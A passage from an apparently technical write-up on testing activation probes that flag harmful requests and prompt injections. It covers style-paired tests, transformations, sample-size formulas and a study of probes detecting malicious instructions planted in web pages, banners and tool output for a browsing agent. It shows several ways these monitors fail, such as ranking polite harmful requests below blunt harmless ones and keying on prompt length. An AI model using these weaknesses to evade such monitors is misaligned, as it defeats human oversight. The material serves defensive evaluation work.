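Among requests written in the same style, the harmful version scores slightly higher than the harmless one, with an AUROC of 0.59. But polite harmful requests score far below blunt harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.04. A test that only used pairs matched on style would show that the probe only weakly separates harmful from harmless content, but it would miss the inversion. The test also needs to compare polite harmful requests with blunt harmless ones.

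The same design works for any property that might reverse a feature's meaning, such as negation, language or whether the user wants to cause a poisoning or prevent one. The writer knows the intended labels, so the main task is checking that each version sounds natural and has the right meaning. Adding such examples to the training data can also help, as paired and style-varied training did in earlier experiments, but the developer then needs new examples for testing.

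Automatic transformations such as translation, paraphrase and encoding can extend the test with little effort. Developers should first apply each transformation to both classes, as Luo and colleagues did with encodings, so that the transformation cannot indicate the label. They should then look for inversion by transforming only the harmless prompts in a second run and only the harmful ones in a third. Someone should also read a sample of the transformed prompts, since a transformation may change a request's meaning.

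A text-only baseline trained on the same prompts as the probe can help explain the results of these tests. If its AUROC on the target data is below 0.5, surface cues such as words, length or punctuation have reversed their association with harm. An AUROC above 0.5 is only mildly reassuring, because activations also contain information that word counts miss.

Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca typically do not. Final punctuation alone would almost perfectly separate the two collections, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before fitting any probes. Luo and colleagues tested length and found that it explained little, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.62 across their conditions.

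### Target samples, long conversations and outcomes

With more target labels, a developer can fit a second probe on the target data and compare it with the original using Mahalanobis cosine similarity rather than the ordinary angle, which can be large even when each probe works well on the other's data. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that harm directions from two ways of combining tokens were about 73° apart, yet each had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on the other's activations.

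Llorente-Saguer used 100 labelled examples per class to fit each direction, and a fair comparison needs separate examples for testing. The comparison therefore suits diagnosis better than detection. For example, a developer could look for features on which the two probes have opposite weights.

Probes that monitor conversations need to be tested late in them, where the factuality probes of Lampinen and colleagues inverted. A developer can insert the same labelled requests at the start of a conversation, after a few turns and after many turns, then calculate the AUROC at each point. Some requests should concern the conversation's topic, because the factuality probes inverted on questions about it. The developer can reuse existing labels for requests whose meaning doesn't depend on the earlier text. A request such as "Now do the same for the second one" would need a new label each time.

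If the aim is to stop harmful answers, the test also needs outcome labels. The developer runs the requests through the model the probe will protect, has people or other models judge the replies, and measures whether the probe scores successful attacks higher than failed ones. The filter that Luo and colleagues tested on disguised harmful requests mostly blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. As a result, 35% of the requests it let through succeeded, compared with 27% of all the requests. A classifier trained on outcomes let through the same number of requests, and only 6% of those succeeded.

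### How many labels a check needs

The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless items:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) )

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the probability that two random harmful items both score above one random harmless item, and Q₂ the probability that one random harmful item scores above two random harmless ones. The formula includes them because the pairs that make up an AUROC share items and so are not independent.

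For a true AUROC of 0.3 and 25 items per class, Q₁ is 0.176 and Q₂ is 0.138. The standard error is √(3.45/625), or about 0.074. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 0.15 to 0.45, which is entirely below 0.5, so an observed AUROC of 0.3 would be clear evidence of inversion. The table gives the intervals for other sample sizes.

| Items per class | Interval around 0.3 | Interval around 0.4 |
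|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.48 |

Twenty-five items per class is a minimum, because the observed AUROC will vary around the true one. If the true value is 0.3, roughly 70% of samples that size will give a confidence interval entirely below 0.5. Extra harmless items help and are usually easy to find. With 25 harmful items and 1,000 harmless, the standard error falls to roughly 0.05.

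The formula assumes that items are independent, so 25 rewordings of five requests provide much less evidence than 25 separate requests. Luo and colleagues estimated that their 23 tests of attack success, which shared a pool of 200 requests, provided about as much evidence as 2.5 independent tests.

Choosing a reliable cut-off takes more labels than checking the sign. If a developer wants cut-offs that each cover at least 95% of their class, with 95% confidence that both do, they need at least 86 labelled examples per class, according to Han and colleagues' formula.

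The greater difficulty is finding harmful examples. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer must label about 25,000 random requests to find 25 harmful ones, and chance could easily make that number 15 or 35. Checking each language or format separately multiplies the number of requests to label.

Targeted collection takes less work but introduces its own distribution shift. A keyword search finds harmful requests with obvious wording, which a probe that relies on wording is most likely to rank correctly. Requests written by testers may differ from those of real attackers. Labelling only the requests that the probe flags is worse, because an inverted probe tends to give harmful requests low scores, which keeps them out of the sample.

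A language model could label the 25,000 requests first, and people could then check only those it marks as harmful and a random sample of the rest. This would greatly reduce human work, but the resulting sample would underrepresent any kind of harm the model tends to miss. A sensible compromise is to run frequent tests on targeted examples and occasionally check the results against a random sample.

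### A protocol for hidden-state probes

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) presents a protocol that combines several of these ideas. The researchers studied probes meant to detect malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The probes used the hidden states (activations) of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots and text to operate websites. The researchers used 80 recorded web tasks, 20 of them for testing, and put the instructions in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text or in the output of a tool.

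The probe for banners separated steps with a malicious banner from ordinary steps with an AUROC of 0.998. The probes for page text and tool output scored 0.705 and 0.771. Li and colleagues then added two controls.

The first was a classifier that used only four numbers: the step's position, the task's length, the prompt's length and the change in prompt length from the clean version. It had an AUROC of 1.000 for both kinds of text attack, because every attack made the prompt longer. A classifier could therefore pass the test without detecting malice, although this does not prove that the probes used length.

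The second control replaced the malicious banner with other banners of the same size, colour and position.

| Control banner | AUROC, control banner against ordinary steps | AUROC, malicious banner against control banner |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacted to scrambled text as strongly as to malicious instructions. It still tended to score malicious instructions above harmless ones, so it may have detected some meaning, but that comparison used only five harmless instructions. Li and colleagues recommend comparing malicious items directly with control items and reporting the result. They also recommend resampling whole tasks when calculating confidence intervals, because steps in the same task are not independent.

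When Li and colleagues compared malicious text with harmless text of similar length, the probes ranked the harmless text higher. The AUROC was 0.355 for page text (95% interval 0.232 to 0.493) and 0.362 for tool output (0.211 to 0.520). Only the page-text interval is entirely below chance, and only just. Li and colleagues call this a diagnostic and not proof that the probes ignore content, because they matched the lengths only approximately.

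The other result concerns transfer from text attacks to banners. In the main experiment, a probe trained on both kinds of text attack had an AUROC of 0.512 on banners, which is indistinguishable from chance. It scored below chance only in an early five-task trial, which Li and colleagues report "only as a sanity check". The study is therefore not evidence that transfer between text and images inverts a probe.

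The protocol is also provisional. Li and colleagues fixed their main analysis in advance but added both controls after seeing the score of 0.998. They tested the full set of controls on only one model and one collection of tasks, and they describe its wider usefulness as a conjecture. The controls are still easy to adapt to harm probes, where a harmless request with the same format, length and tone as the harmful one would replace the control banner.

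### Matching tests to causes

A random labelled sample is the only test in the table that can detect an inversion in current traffic regardless of its cause, but it does not identify that cause. The other tests require fewer resources or provide more information about particular causes.

| Test | Causes it can detect | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of target traffic | Any cause present in the traffic, without identifying it | At least 25 items per class; about 25,000 labels if one request in 1,000 is harmful |
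| Signed transfer matrix | Words, styles or label definitions specific to a dataset | None if the datasets already have labels for both classes |
| Four versions of each request | Reliance on style, or a feature whose meaning depends on a second property | Writing and checking at least 25 sets |
| Transforming both classes, then one | Loss of signal, then reversal caused by format or language | Reuses labels; someone checks a sample for changes in meaning |
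| Text-only baseline | Wording, length or punctuation whose link with harm has reversed | Reuses the target labels |
| Comparison with a probe fitted on target data | A change in which features separate the classes | About 100 items per class, plus a separate test set |
| Repeated tests during a conversation | Reversals caused by earlier text | Reuses labels unless the context changes them |
| Outcome labels | A score that ranks harmfulness correctly but attack success backwards | New replies and judgements for each protected model |
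| Average confidence | No cause reliably | None |
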